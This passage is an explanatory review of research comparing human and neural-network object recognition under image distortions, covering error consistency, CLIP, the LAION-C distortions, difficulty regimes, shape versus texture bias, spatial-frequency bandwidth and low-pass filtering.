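They also tried to find out what made CLIP different. The combination of learning from text and using a vision transformer seemed to matter. Learning from text was not enough by itself, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did very poorly on the altered pictures. A large training set was not enough either, as Noisy Student shows. Better labels were also not enough, since a ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels for ImageNet was no more robust than one trained on the usual labels. The tests of labels and text measured accuracy, so they can't show directly why CLIP's errors are more human-like.

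### Which differences hold up

Geirhos and colleagues published the error consistencies in 2021 without confidence intervals. In 2025 Klein and colleagues estimated them by resampling the trials 10,000 times and repeating the entire calculation each time, from single conditions to the average over all distortions. The main finding held, as people were still more consistent with each other than models were with people. The ranking of individual models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

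Klein and colleagues measured the stability of the whole ranking by using Kendall's tau to compare the original order with the order in each resample. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, and it averaged 0.88. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so the share that keeps its order is (1 + 0.88)/2, or 94%. They mistakenly describe the result as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, and about 80 of these would swap in a typical resample.

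The ranking is therefore fairly stable overall but unreliable in detail. A model near the top very probably agrees with people more than one near the bottom does, but these data can't show whether a new training method moved a model from tenth place to seventh. Bootstrapping the difference between two models could resolve some close cases.

Results for a single distortion are much less certain than the overall average, as Klein and colleagues show with the wide intervals for phase noise. The models also rank differently across the 17 sets. The rankings all correlate positively, though some of the correlations are not high. A researcher who tests only one or two distortions could reach a different conclusion about which model is most human-like.

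Brain-Score uses the same human data and divides each model's error consistency in a condition by the human-human value. Klein and colleagues reversed this division to recover the original values, but they couldn't resample the models' trials because nobody had stored them, so they simulated trials with their copying model. The simulation also needs each model's accuracy, which they didn't know, so they used the middle of the range that the model's error consistency allows.

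Among the 30 models that agreed most with people, a version of CLIP again came first, and any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. The uncertainty intervals are estimates that depend on the assumed accuracies. They are narrower under the most favourable assumption, but Klein and colleagues think the wider ones are closer to the truth. These assumptions would be unnecessary if benchmarks stored each model's answer to each picture.

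### New distortions for models trained on the web

By 2025, many of the standard distortions had become a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* reports that noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated images, like those in ImageNet-C, are easy to find in LAION-400M, a collection of web images used to train vision models. These distortions are therefore no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on such a collection.

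The researchers therefore designed six distortions that should be rare on the web and applied each at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the intensities. "Best model" means the best of 18 models with published scores.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
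| Glitched | shifts blocks sideways and pulls the colour layers apart | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | covers it with small patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

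The evidence that these distortions are unfamiliar to the models is reasonable but indirect. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION was about 70 from the new pictures and about 40 from ImageNet-C. The researchers also point out that models do much worse on the new distortions, but this is weaker evidence because a picture can be hard without being unfamiliar. The web also contains some photographic mosaics and glitch art, although they are surely rarer than blurred snapshots.

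Nineteen people each judged 600 pictures in the laboratory, 300 for each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400 trials. They again chose from 16 categories, most of them different from the earlier ones, and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with a fifth of a second in the earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to click. Brief viewing therefore cannot explain why some people were less accurate than the models here.

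### Have the best models overtaken people?

The best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best people on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and all participants averaged 47.0%. EVA's lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three, the best person and the best model have similar scores, with the person slightly ahead on two. With 300 pictures per person, a score has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so neither side clearly leads on these three.

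The comparison is also between the best of 18 models and the best of about six people for each distortion, and a larger group of people would probably include someone better. This could matter for mosaics and vertical lines but could hardly close the 35-point gap on the checkerboard. Models in general have not overtaken people either. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%, far below the average person.

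It is less clear how the best models do so well when most of the object is hidden. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object. The researchers suggest that models use the background that remains visible, and that some have an advantage because their training included filling in missing parts of pictures. The experiments did not test either explanation. The published figures for the two distortions that cover the object are also inconsistent. For one large vision transformer, the reported average accuracy on geometric shapes is 64.4%, but the accuracies at the five intensities average only 12%. For stickers, the corresponding figures are 24.6% and 45%. The size of the models' lead on these distortions therefore needs checking.

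The distortions leave much usable information in the pictures. After the same transformer was trained further on about 336,000 pictures altered in these six ways, its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2 to 80.6% on mosaics. As in 2018, a network could learn to handle a distortion very well by training on it.

The researchers also tested two multimodal chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000 pictures. The prompt listed the 16 categories and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person but below the best people. Both models beat the average person on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, but Gemini did worse than the average person on the other three, and GPT-4o did worse on two of those.

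The models make some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, GPT-4o called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly and explained that many of the small pictures in it showed butterflies. On stickers, its errors typically reflected what the patches showed. These are selected examples, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Both models are also two years old, so their scores and mistakes cannot be taken as representative of chat models in 2026.

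There is less evidence about errors than about accuracy. *LAION-C* gives the error consistency between people and models as 0 to 0.4 in its text but 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. The researchers note that this resembles the range from 2021 and conclude that the newer models have become more accurate but not more human-like. However, only one person saw each picture, so the study has no measure of agreement between people for comparison. On the cue-conflict pictures of 2020, error consistency between two people was only 0.331. A value of 0.4 could therefore be low for the new distortions or as high as two people would reach, and telling which would require a second person's answers to the same pictures.

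## Does the match depend on how hard the images are for people?

Two people agree more on some images than on others, so the standard for judging models changes with the images. Averaging over mild and severe distortions hides this. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked models by their similarity to people separately in near-OOD and far-OOD, two of the four regimes they had defined by human accuracy. They tested 31 models, which were CNNs such as VGG and ResNet, ViTs, and VLMs, most of them versions of CLIP. The families ranked differently in the two regimes.

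### Agreement among people

Error consistency (EC) between people is roughly the same for every distortion in near-OOD and much lower in extreme-OOD. In between, it drops sharply in far-OOD for uniform noise and phase noise, but more gradually for high-pass filtering. Misclassification agreement (MA), which compares the wrong labels on shared errors, also falls as the images get harder.

EC and MA don't always rise and fall together. In near-OOD, people have similar EC on noisy and blurred pictures, but their MA is much higher on the noisy ones. With Eidolon II, people often miss different pictures, but when two people miss the same one, they tend to give it the same wrong label. At 5% contrast, in far-OOD, they agree strongly on which pictures they can recognise but hardly at all on the wrong labels. This may be because people who can't recognise a very faint picture rarely see a wrong object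 in it and simply guess.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people use different strategies at different levels of difficulty. They argue that mild distortions create "false leads" that draw several people to the same wrong answer, while errors under stronger distortions depend more on the observer. But more frequent guessing could explain much of the fall in MA without any change of strategy. If people either recognised a picture or guessed at random among the 16 categories, then at 40% accuracy, 64% of their answers would be guesses, and their wrong labels would match only by chance.

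On some distortions, EC between people rises slightly at first as the pictures get harder, and Xu and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The measure itself may account for part of the rise. In the simplified model where two observers' evidence correlates at 0.5, EC is 0.20 if both are right on 95% of pictures, 0.25 at 90% and 0.31 at 75%. We would therefore expect a small rise even if the people were equally similar at every level of difficulty.

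### Severity matters more than the type of distortion

If blur caused its own kind of mistake, people's errors under weak blur would look like their errors under strong blur. Xu and colleagues tested this with class-level error divergence (CLED), which can compare wrong labels given to different pictures. They calculated CLED for every pair of conditions, then checked whether errors were more similar in pairs from the same distortion type or the same regime than in other pairs.

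They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. A negative value means that errors are more alike within a group than between groups. The value was −0.599 when they grouped conditions by regime and −0.161 when they grouped by distortion type. They also shuffled the group labels many times to see what gaps chance would produce. Both observed gaps were larger than most of these, though the gap for distortion type was only modestly so (p = 0.025).

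Some of the advantage for severity probably comes from CLED's smoothing of small counts. Each condition has about 40 human answers per category. Suppose people make four errors on cats in an easy condition, three "dog" and one "bear", and 16 in a harder one, twelve "dog" and four "bear". The proportions are identical, but after smoothing they differ by 0.06 bits. Two conditions with four errors each, split three to one but with no labels in common, would differ by only 0.18 bits. Smoothing therefore makes conditions with different error rates look less alike than they are, and conditions in the same regime have similar error rates by construction. It may also help explain why the near-OOD conditions, which have few errors, cluster tightly. Drawing the same number of errors from each condition would show how much of the effect remains.

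### The alignment ratio

To rank models across distortions, Xu and colleagues divide a model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other:

alignment ratio = (mean of EC and MA between model and people) / (mean of EC and MA between people)

Suppose a model has an EC of 0.20 and an MA of 0.10 with people on one set of blurred pictures, while people have an EC of 0.40 and an MA of 0.20 with each other. The mean is 0.15 for the model and 0.30 for people, so the ratio is 0.5. For the overall ranking in a regime, the researchers take one representative condition per distortion type and average the ratios.

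The ratio doesn't penalize a model for low agreement on images where people also agree little with each other. But it becomes unstable when human agreement is low. If people's mean agreement is only 0.10, a chance increase of 0.05 in the model's score raises the ratio by 0.5. This is a bigger problem in far-OOD, and with four people per condition, the human mean comes from only six pairs. The ratio can also exceed 1, since a model could in principle agree with a person more than a second person does.

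### The ranking changes with difficulty

| Regime | Higher alignment ratio | Lower alignment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | VLMs, CNNs | ViTs |
| Far-OOD | VLMs, ViTs | CNNs |

CNNs' errors are more human-like than ViTs' when the images are moderately hard for people, but less human-like when the images are very hard. VLMs rank high in both cases. The differences between the two columns are statistically significant (p < 0.01). One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and ViTs, but the abstract and results both give the order reported here.

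The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat every model as an independent case. Twelve of the CNNs represent only three designs, with four versions each of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The family labels are also inconsistent for EfficientNet, which Xu and colleagues list among the CNNs when they describe their models but group with the ViTs in one analysis.

Even the best models agree with people much less overall than people agree with each other. They come closest in their choice of wrong labels. On mildly distorted images (near-OOD), several models approach human-human MA, so when one of these models and a person both misclassify an image, they often give it the same wrong label.

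### One distortion from mild to severe

Blur is an example of how much the result for one distortion can differ from the average. Xu and colleagues call it low-pass filtering because it keeps the coarse variations in a picture and removes the fine ones. The human accuracies below are again back-calculated from their significance tests.

| Blur setting | Human accuracy | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | −5.7 |
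| 7 | 59% | −6.3 |
| 10 | 38% | −9.4 |
| 15 | 20% | −12.6 |
| 40 | chance | about −17 |

At the weakest setting, 1, the blur hardly affects people, and models are usually more accurate than people. As the blur gets stronger, people become more accurate than most models. People still agree with each other more than with any family of models, and their EC is high. This is the only distortion in near-OOD on which ViTs have a higher EC with people than CNNs do.

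Blurred images probably become far-OOD between settings 7 and 10, where human accuracy drops by about 20 points. Human-human EC then falls more than under almost any other distortion, so the gap between it and human-model EC narrows. CNNs' EC with people approaches zero, while VLMs' EC with people is exceptionally high. However, people still choose the same wrong labels as each other fairly often, and the gap between human-human and human-model MA is larger for blur than for contrast or high-pass filtering. A model can therefore predict quite well which strongly blurred images people will misclassify without predicting which wrong labels they will choose.

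On low-contrast images, however, most models are more accurate than people, and CNNs remain competitive with the other families even in far-OOD. A researcher who tested only contrast would have missed the CNNs' collapse.

### Do model families fail in their own ways?

Xu and colleagues also asked whether models of similar design resemble people in similar ways. For each model, they listed its EC and MA with people on every distortion type, then measured the distance between each pair of lists. They compared distances within a model family with distances between families, and shuffled the family labels to see what difference would arise by chance.

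| Comparison | p in near-OOD | p in far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs, ViTs and VLMs | 0.001 | < 0.0005 |
| Designs within the CNNs (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and others) | 0.005 | < 0.0005 |
| Designs within the ViTs | 0.336 | 0.057 |
| Designs within the VLMs | 0.014 | 0.005 |

The three large families have distinct profiles, especially in far-OOD. The designs within the CNNs and within the VLMs also have distinct profiles, but the designs within the ViTs can't be told apart reliably. With only about nine ViTs, the test could easily miss a real difference.

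Two versions of VGG have similar accuracy on each distortion. Because EC depends on accuracy, this alone would make their profiles more similar, so a distinct profile doesn't necessarily mean that a model processes images in a distinct way.

### Could accuracy explain the ranking?

Accuracy could also affect the ranking of CNNs and ViTs. EC falls when two observers' accuracies differ, so a ViT could score low in near-OOD just because it makes fewer mistakes than people on mildly distorted pictures. The alignment ratio adjusts for how well people agree in a condition but not for each model's accuracy, and Xu and colleagues don't control for that in any other way.

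The table below uses the simplified model to show how large the effect could be. Every row has the same underlying similarity (a correlation of 0.5). The last column divides EC by the value for two people in that condition.

| Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy | EC | Relative to two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 85% | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
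| 40% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.52 |

If ViTs exceed human accuracy on the easier images and CNNs fall far below it on the hardest ones, the two families would swap ranks even if both resembled people equally at every difficulty level. VLMs could rank high at every level because their accuracy stays close to human accuracy. In the 2021 benchmark, CLIP came closest to human accuracy. These explanations are inferences from how EC works, not findings.

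The results for blur fit this explanation. Blur is the distortion on which people beat most models in near-OOD, so a more accurate model gets closer to human accuracy instead of exceeding it. It is also the exception on which ViTs overtake CNNs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that more accurate models made more human-like errors on blurred images, but not on the sets where models had passed people.

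MA provides some evidence against this. MA uses only shared errors, so a gap in accuracy makes it noisier but doesn't directly lower it. Under uniform noise in near-OOD, CNNs have high MA with people and ViTs have low MA, which suggests a real difference in what the two families confuse. The far-OOD result is harder to defend using MA. CNNs have very low MA there on every distortion, but a network that gave the same answer to almost every image would too.

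Comparing CNNs and ViTs that have the same accuracy in the same condition would settle the matter fairly easily. Until someone does, the reversal in the scores between near- and far-OOD may or may not reflect a difference in how the two families recognise objects.

### Architecture or training?

The families also differ in their training data. Most of the ViTs and all the CNNs except EfficientNet were trained on ImageNet, while OpenAI's versions of CLIP were trained on a far larger collection of images with text. The high rank of the VLMs could come from language, the amount of data, or similar distortions in the training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from text guides VLMs towards human-like confusions as long as enough of the image remains, but they leave open how much of the difference between families comes from architecture and how much from training.

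*VFA* (2024), a study of large vision models, offers some evidence that training matters. It reports that larger models, more data and using several kinds of input all bring models closer to human perception. It also reports a strong correlation between accuracy on out-of-distribution images and similarity to people, which again suggests that the two are hard to separate.

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from the VLMs. The versions of CLIP with a CNN image encoder are more human-like in near-OOD than in far-OOD, as ordinary CNNs are. This makes it less likely that the decline in CNNs' human-likeness is due only to a small training set. But the ResNet-50 version of CLIP also did very poorly on altered pictures in 2021, so low accuracy could again be responsible.

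### Difficulty picture by picture

The regimes grade whole conditions by difficulty, but Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, graded single undistorted pictures from CIFAR-10. Each picture had three human labels, one from each of three sets that were about 82% accurate. They trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 pictures with these labels, using methods designed to cope with wrong labels, and tested them on 10,000 others. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 84.5 to 90.0%, all higher than that of any set of human labels.

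They first sorted the images by difficulty for machines, measured either by a classifier's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) or by the share of classifiers that were right. Human accuracy hardly depended on either measure. A line fitted to the results puts human accuracy at about 73% when a classifier's confidence is 0.3 and 81% when it is 1. People were less accurate than the machines overall, but more accurate on images where the machines' confidence was low.

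The result for confidence is more convincing than the one for agreement between classifiers. Selecting pictures that most classifiers got wrong guarantees that the classifiers score badly on them, and almost any other observer will do better. The line fitted for agreement also can't be right for most of the pictures, since it never rises above 76% and people averaged 82%.

Liu and colleagues then sorted pictures by how hard they were for people, measured by how long people took to label them and how much people disagreed on the labels. This time, both human and machine accuracy fell as difficulty rose. So machines tend to do badly on pictures that people find hard, but also on many that people find easy. This supports grading difficulty by human performance, but it also means that a human scale will miss some of the pictures on which people and machines differ most.

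The wrong labels provide less evidence of a difference between people and machines than Liu and colleagues suggest. Machines gave the same wrong labels as each other far more often than people did, but people's wrong labels matched machines' about as often as they matched other people's (p = 0.97). The machines may have agreed more with each other because they all learned from human labels, or careless answers may have made the people look less alike than they were.

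### Combining human and machine answers

When two observers make different errors, one can correct the other. Liu and colleagues first calculated the best possible result for a pair by counting a picture as correct if either partner was right. A classifier with an accuracy of 85.0% reached 95.8% when paired with one set of human labels, but only 92.3% with the best machine partner, although that partner was right on 90.0% of pictures and the human labels on 81.9%.

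The human labels are less accurate than the second classifier, but adding them helps more because the two classifiers share so many errors that the second has little to correct. Error consistency, calculated from these figures, is about 0.11 between the first classifier and the human labels and 0.56 between the two classifiers.

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the human or the machine is right. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the machine's answer unless its confidence was below 0.6, in which case they used the human's.

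| Classifier | Alone | With one human label | With a majority of three human labels | With another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.0% | 90.1% | 93.2% | 87.3% |
| Co-teaching (the most accurate) | 90.0% | 92.7% | – | 91.1% |

The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the threshold appears to have been chosen on the same pictures used to measure the gain. The gain also depends on people being able to see what the picture shows. In far-OOD conditions many human answers are guesses, so the same rule could replace an uncertain but correct machine answer with a guess.

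## Why do the errors differ, and can training bring them closer?

Pairing people with machines works because they make different errors. Researchers have traced the difference to the cues people and machines use, the scale of detail they depend on and what they have learned from. Researchers have also tried to reduce the difference, usually by changing how a network learns. Most of these attempts made networks more accurate on unfamiliar pictures, but only a few experiments measured whether the remaining errors became more like people's.

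### A cat with an elephant's skin

People recognise silhouettes and line drawings much better than ImageNet-trained CNNs do. The networks may depend on surface texture, which such pictures lack. They may also fail because line drawings look very different from the photographs they were trained on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses cue-conflict pictures to separate these explanations. These pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

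The researchers used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or, for man-made things, a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their CNNs recognised, so that no network would miss a cue merely because it couldn't recognise it. They combined these into 1,280 images. Ten people sorted the images into the usual 16 categories, after reading that there were no right or wrong answers.

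Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

An observer who names the shape in 60 of 100 pictures, the texture in 20 and something else in 20 has a shape bias of 60/80, or 75%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
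| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People found it hard to ignore shape. Ten other participants often chose the shape even though the researchers had told them to ignore it and click on the texture.

### Training on paintings

A network might learn texture because ImageNet requires little else. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that classify a picture from small patches, without using how the patches fit together. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

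Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes most of the useful texture but keeps the shapes. This made small patches nearly useless for classification. When trained and tested on the stylised pictures, the same BagNet reached only 10.0% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

Training on the stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design hadn't changed, so its bias towards texture must have come largely from its training data. The new network had not been trained on any of the distortions from the 2018 experiments, but it was more accurate than the standard one on all of them except blur. Noise training had produced a much narrower gain, which did not transfer even from one kind of noise to another.

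The results on ImageNet-C are less clear. The table gives the mean corruption error, on which lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7% |
| Stylised pictures | 77.3% |
| Both | 69.3% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 73.8% |

The network trained only on stylised pictures had the strongest shape bias but no overall advantage. Its corruption error fell from 79.8% to 71.2% for Gaussian noise but rose from 74.7% to 88.8% for defocus blur. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures worked best, so the gain may come more from variety in the training pictures than from a preference for shape.

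Stylised training also seemed to make networks' errors more like people's. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues report that error consistency with people on cue-conflict pictures rose with shape bias across three networks, from 0.068 at a shape bias of 21% to 0.098 at 35% and 0.195 at 81%. However, this test counts the shape as the correct answer, which the standard ResNet-50 gave for 18% of pictures and people gave for about 78%. With accuracies that far apart, error consistency can't exceed about 0.12, whichever pictures the network gets right. Error consistency could therefore reach 0.195 only because accuracy rose too, and nobody has worked out how much of the increase reflects better agreement on which pictures are hard.

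### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the usual interpretation of the cue-conflict experiment. They object that the added "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers more area than the shape because style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object. They also suspect that the silhouette icons used for responses made people more likely to choose by shape.

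In a 2018 control experiment, the networks' preference for texture was weaker when the texture filled only the silhouette of another object, which gives some support to the point about area. The icons are a less likely explanation for the human result, because people strongly favoured shape even when told to choose texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy an observer kept. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt large-scale shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people judged 800 photographs, each shown in one version only and for 200 ms, by choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy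 as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

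The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

### Why the two methods can disagree

A cue-conflict test measures which cue an observer follows when two conflict, while a suppression test measures how much the observer's accuracy depends on one cue when the others remain. Suppose a network adds up its evidence, with 3 units from texture and 2 from shape, and needs only 1 unit to recognise an object. If the cues conflict, it always follows texture, so its shape bias is 0. If texture is removed, the 2 units from shape are still enough, so its accuracy doesn't fall. The same network would look completely biased towards texture in the first test and independent of it in the second.

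The two groups also classify some cues differently. A mass of bottles counts as texture in the 2018 experiment, but it contains many small bottle outlines, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. A network that recognises objects from small pieces, whatever their arrangement, could therefore be described as relying on either texture or local shape.

The claim that local shape matters more than texture has another weakness, because the alterations differ in strength. Using standard image measures, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. We would therefore expect the shuffle to do more damage. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and networks often perform badly on unfamiliar alterations of any kind.

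Comparing observers within a column is safer because they all faced the same alteration. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did in every column, including the one for texture. This is better evidence that people can recognise objects from whichever cues remain than it is for either account of what CNNs prefer. The 2018 result is still a valid measure of preference in those networks, but it does not show that they need texture to recognise ordinary objects.

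Both groups find that training matters a lot. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed, and ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended heavily on texture. But Burgert and colleagues measured only accuracy, so although CLIP's scores are close to the human scores, CLIP could still get different pictures wrong than people do.

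### Which scale of detail do observers use?

Shape and texture are hard to separate, but spatial frequency has an exact definition. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a picture and high frequencies its fine detail. Critical-band masking finds which frequencies an observer depends on by adding noise to one narrow band at a time. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer was using that band. Harvey Fletcher developed the method for hearing, and vision scientists adapted it in 1994 to find the frequencies people use to identify letters.

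Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues applied it to object recognition in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven spatial-frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest), and the band centres ranged from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The people worked online without a time limit.

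For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the observer's sensitivity across the seven bands. Its width at half its height is the bandwidth:

bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ

where σ is the curve's standard deviation in octaves. The human bandwidth was 1.0 octave, with the greatest sensitivity at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Network bandwidths ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Very coarse or very fine noise that leaves people unaffected can therefore make a network fail.

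Networks with narrower bandwidths tended to have more shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding the curve's centre and height raised this to 51%. Adversarial training made networks less like people. In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in their amount of adversarial training, those with more of it resisted adversarial attacks better but also had wider bandwidths. This fits the 2021 finding that adversarially trained networks handle random distortions worse.

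The bandwidths are imprecise because the bands are an octave apart, so the test can't distinguish a bandwidth of one octave from a much narrower one. A band also counts as zero if even the strongest noise leaves accuracy above 50%. A network that tolerates less noise of every kind will have fewer zeros and so a wider curve, even if it relies most on the same frequencies. Some of the difference in bandwidth between people and networks may therefore come from the networks' lower tolerance of noise in general.

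*VFA* extended the measurement to more than 1,200 models. Larger models had narrower bandwidths, as did models trained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet. The trend line would reach the human value at about 31 billion parameters, although some existing models already match it, including a version of BEiT-v2, a transformer that learned partly from CLIP. Bandwidth correlated with accuracy on the model-vs-human pictures at −0.4, so it accounts for about 16% of the variation in accuracy. Shape bias correlated with accuracy at only 0.13. These results are again about accuracy, and a human-like bandwidth doesn't guarantee human-like errors.

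### Blurring the model's pictures

In 2023, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported that Imagen, a text-to-image model, made the most human-like errors yet when they used it as a classifier. A generative classifier like this picks the label that best accounts for the picture, whereas an ordinary, discriminative one learns only to tell the classes apart. The researchers suggested that learning to generate pictures, or the noise used in that training, might explain the result. Some vision scientists think that the brain also recognises things by generating predictions of what it will see.

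In *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64, which discards fine detail. To test whether this step would have the same effect on an ordinary discriminative model, the researchers shrank or blurred pictures before giving them to a large open version of CLIP. They then compared its answers with those of people who had seen the unfiltered pictures. The scores cover all 17 sets in model-vs-human.

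| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, unfiltered pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring the images closed more than half of the gap in error consistency between CLIP and people without any retraining, but it also made CLIP less accurate. For most of the other models, agreement with people also rose as the blur got stronger, up to a certain level, and then fell.

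Matching human accuracy explains part of the rise. But in the simplified model with evidence correlated at 0.5, a fall in accuracy from 78% to 72% raises error consistency by only about 0.01. The effect could be larger in individual conditions, where the gaps in accuracy are wider than the gap between the averages. Lowering a model's accuracy is not enough to make its errors match people's. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy dropped sharply and error consistency was low.

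The researchers think blurring works because it resembles what human vision does to a picture shown for 200 ms. The eye's optics and the early stages of vision weaken fine detail, especially during a brief glance. The blur that gave the best agreement was close to the one that best fits human contrast sensitivity at that duration. A filter built directly from the human sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365. This result is the most convincing because the researchers derived the filter from earlier measurements of human vision, whereas they chose the best blur by its benchmark score. Some of the disagreement in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from fine detail that models could use but people could not use in 200 ms.

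But a blur this strong removes more than three quarters of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and almost all of it at 56, the range people relied on most in the masking experiment. Viewing times may explain the conflict, since people in that experiment could look for as long as they liked. Subramanian and colleagues also note that adding noise to a frequency band and filtering out the band give different results in people.

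Shrinking the pictures is enough to give a discriminative model higher error consistency than Imagen, so Imagen's scores are no longer good evidence for generative vision. But with pictures shrunk to Imagen's size, CLIP's shape bias was only 91%, compared with Imagen's 99%. Only a version of Imagen that takes full-size pictures could show whether generative training adds anything.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest error consistency any model could achieve on the benchmark is 0.67, at an accuracy of 67%. A model can exceed the human-human value of 0.43 because it can match the majority of people on each picture, which individual people often don't. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible error consistency approaches 0, so beyond a certain point a model can't become both more accurate and more human in its errors.

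### Is it a matter of experience?

People might be robust simply because, like the best models, they have seen so much. Testing children is one way to check this, since they have had less time to gain that experience.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15. Even the four- to six-year-olds recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet, and children of all ages relied on shape much as adults do. The researchers estimated how many images a child has seen and concluded that children become robust with less data than the networks that match them.

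The estimate of how many images a child has seen depends on what counts as one image. The eyes move several times a second, but successive glances mostly show the same scene, so counting every glance gives a much larger number than counting only new scenes. Children also see objects move and can walk around them, which photographs don't allow. The study is good evidence that human robustness doesn't build up slowly through years of seeing distorted things, but it can't separate the effect of early experience from that of a visual system already shaped by evolution.

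For models, more data has improved accuracy more reliably than agreement, as the results for Noisy Student showed.

### Training on human judgements

Researchers can also teach a network directly which things people see as similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well, implying that the other two are more alike. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same task to networks. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and its odd one out is the picture that isn't in the pair with the most similar lists. The score is how often the network's choice matches the person's, and guessing gives 33%.

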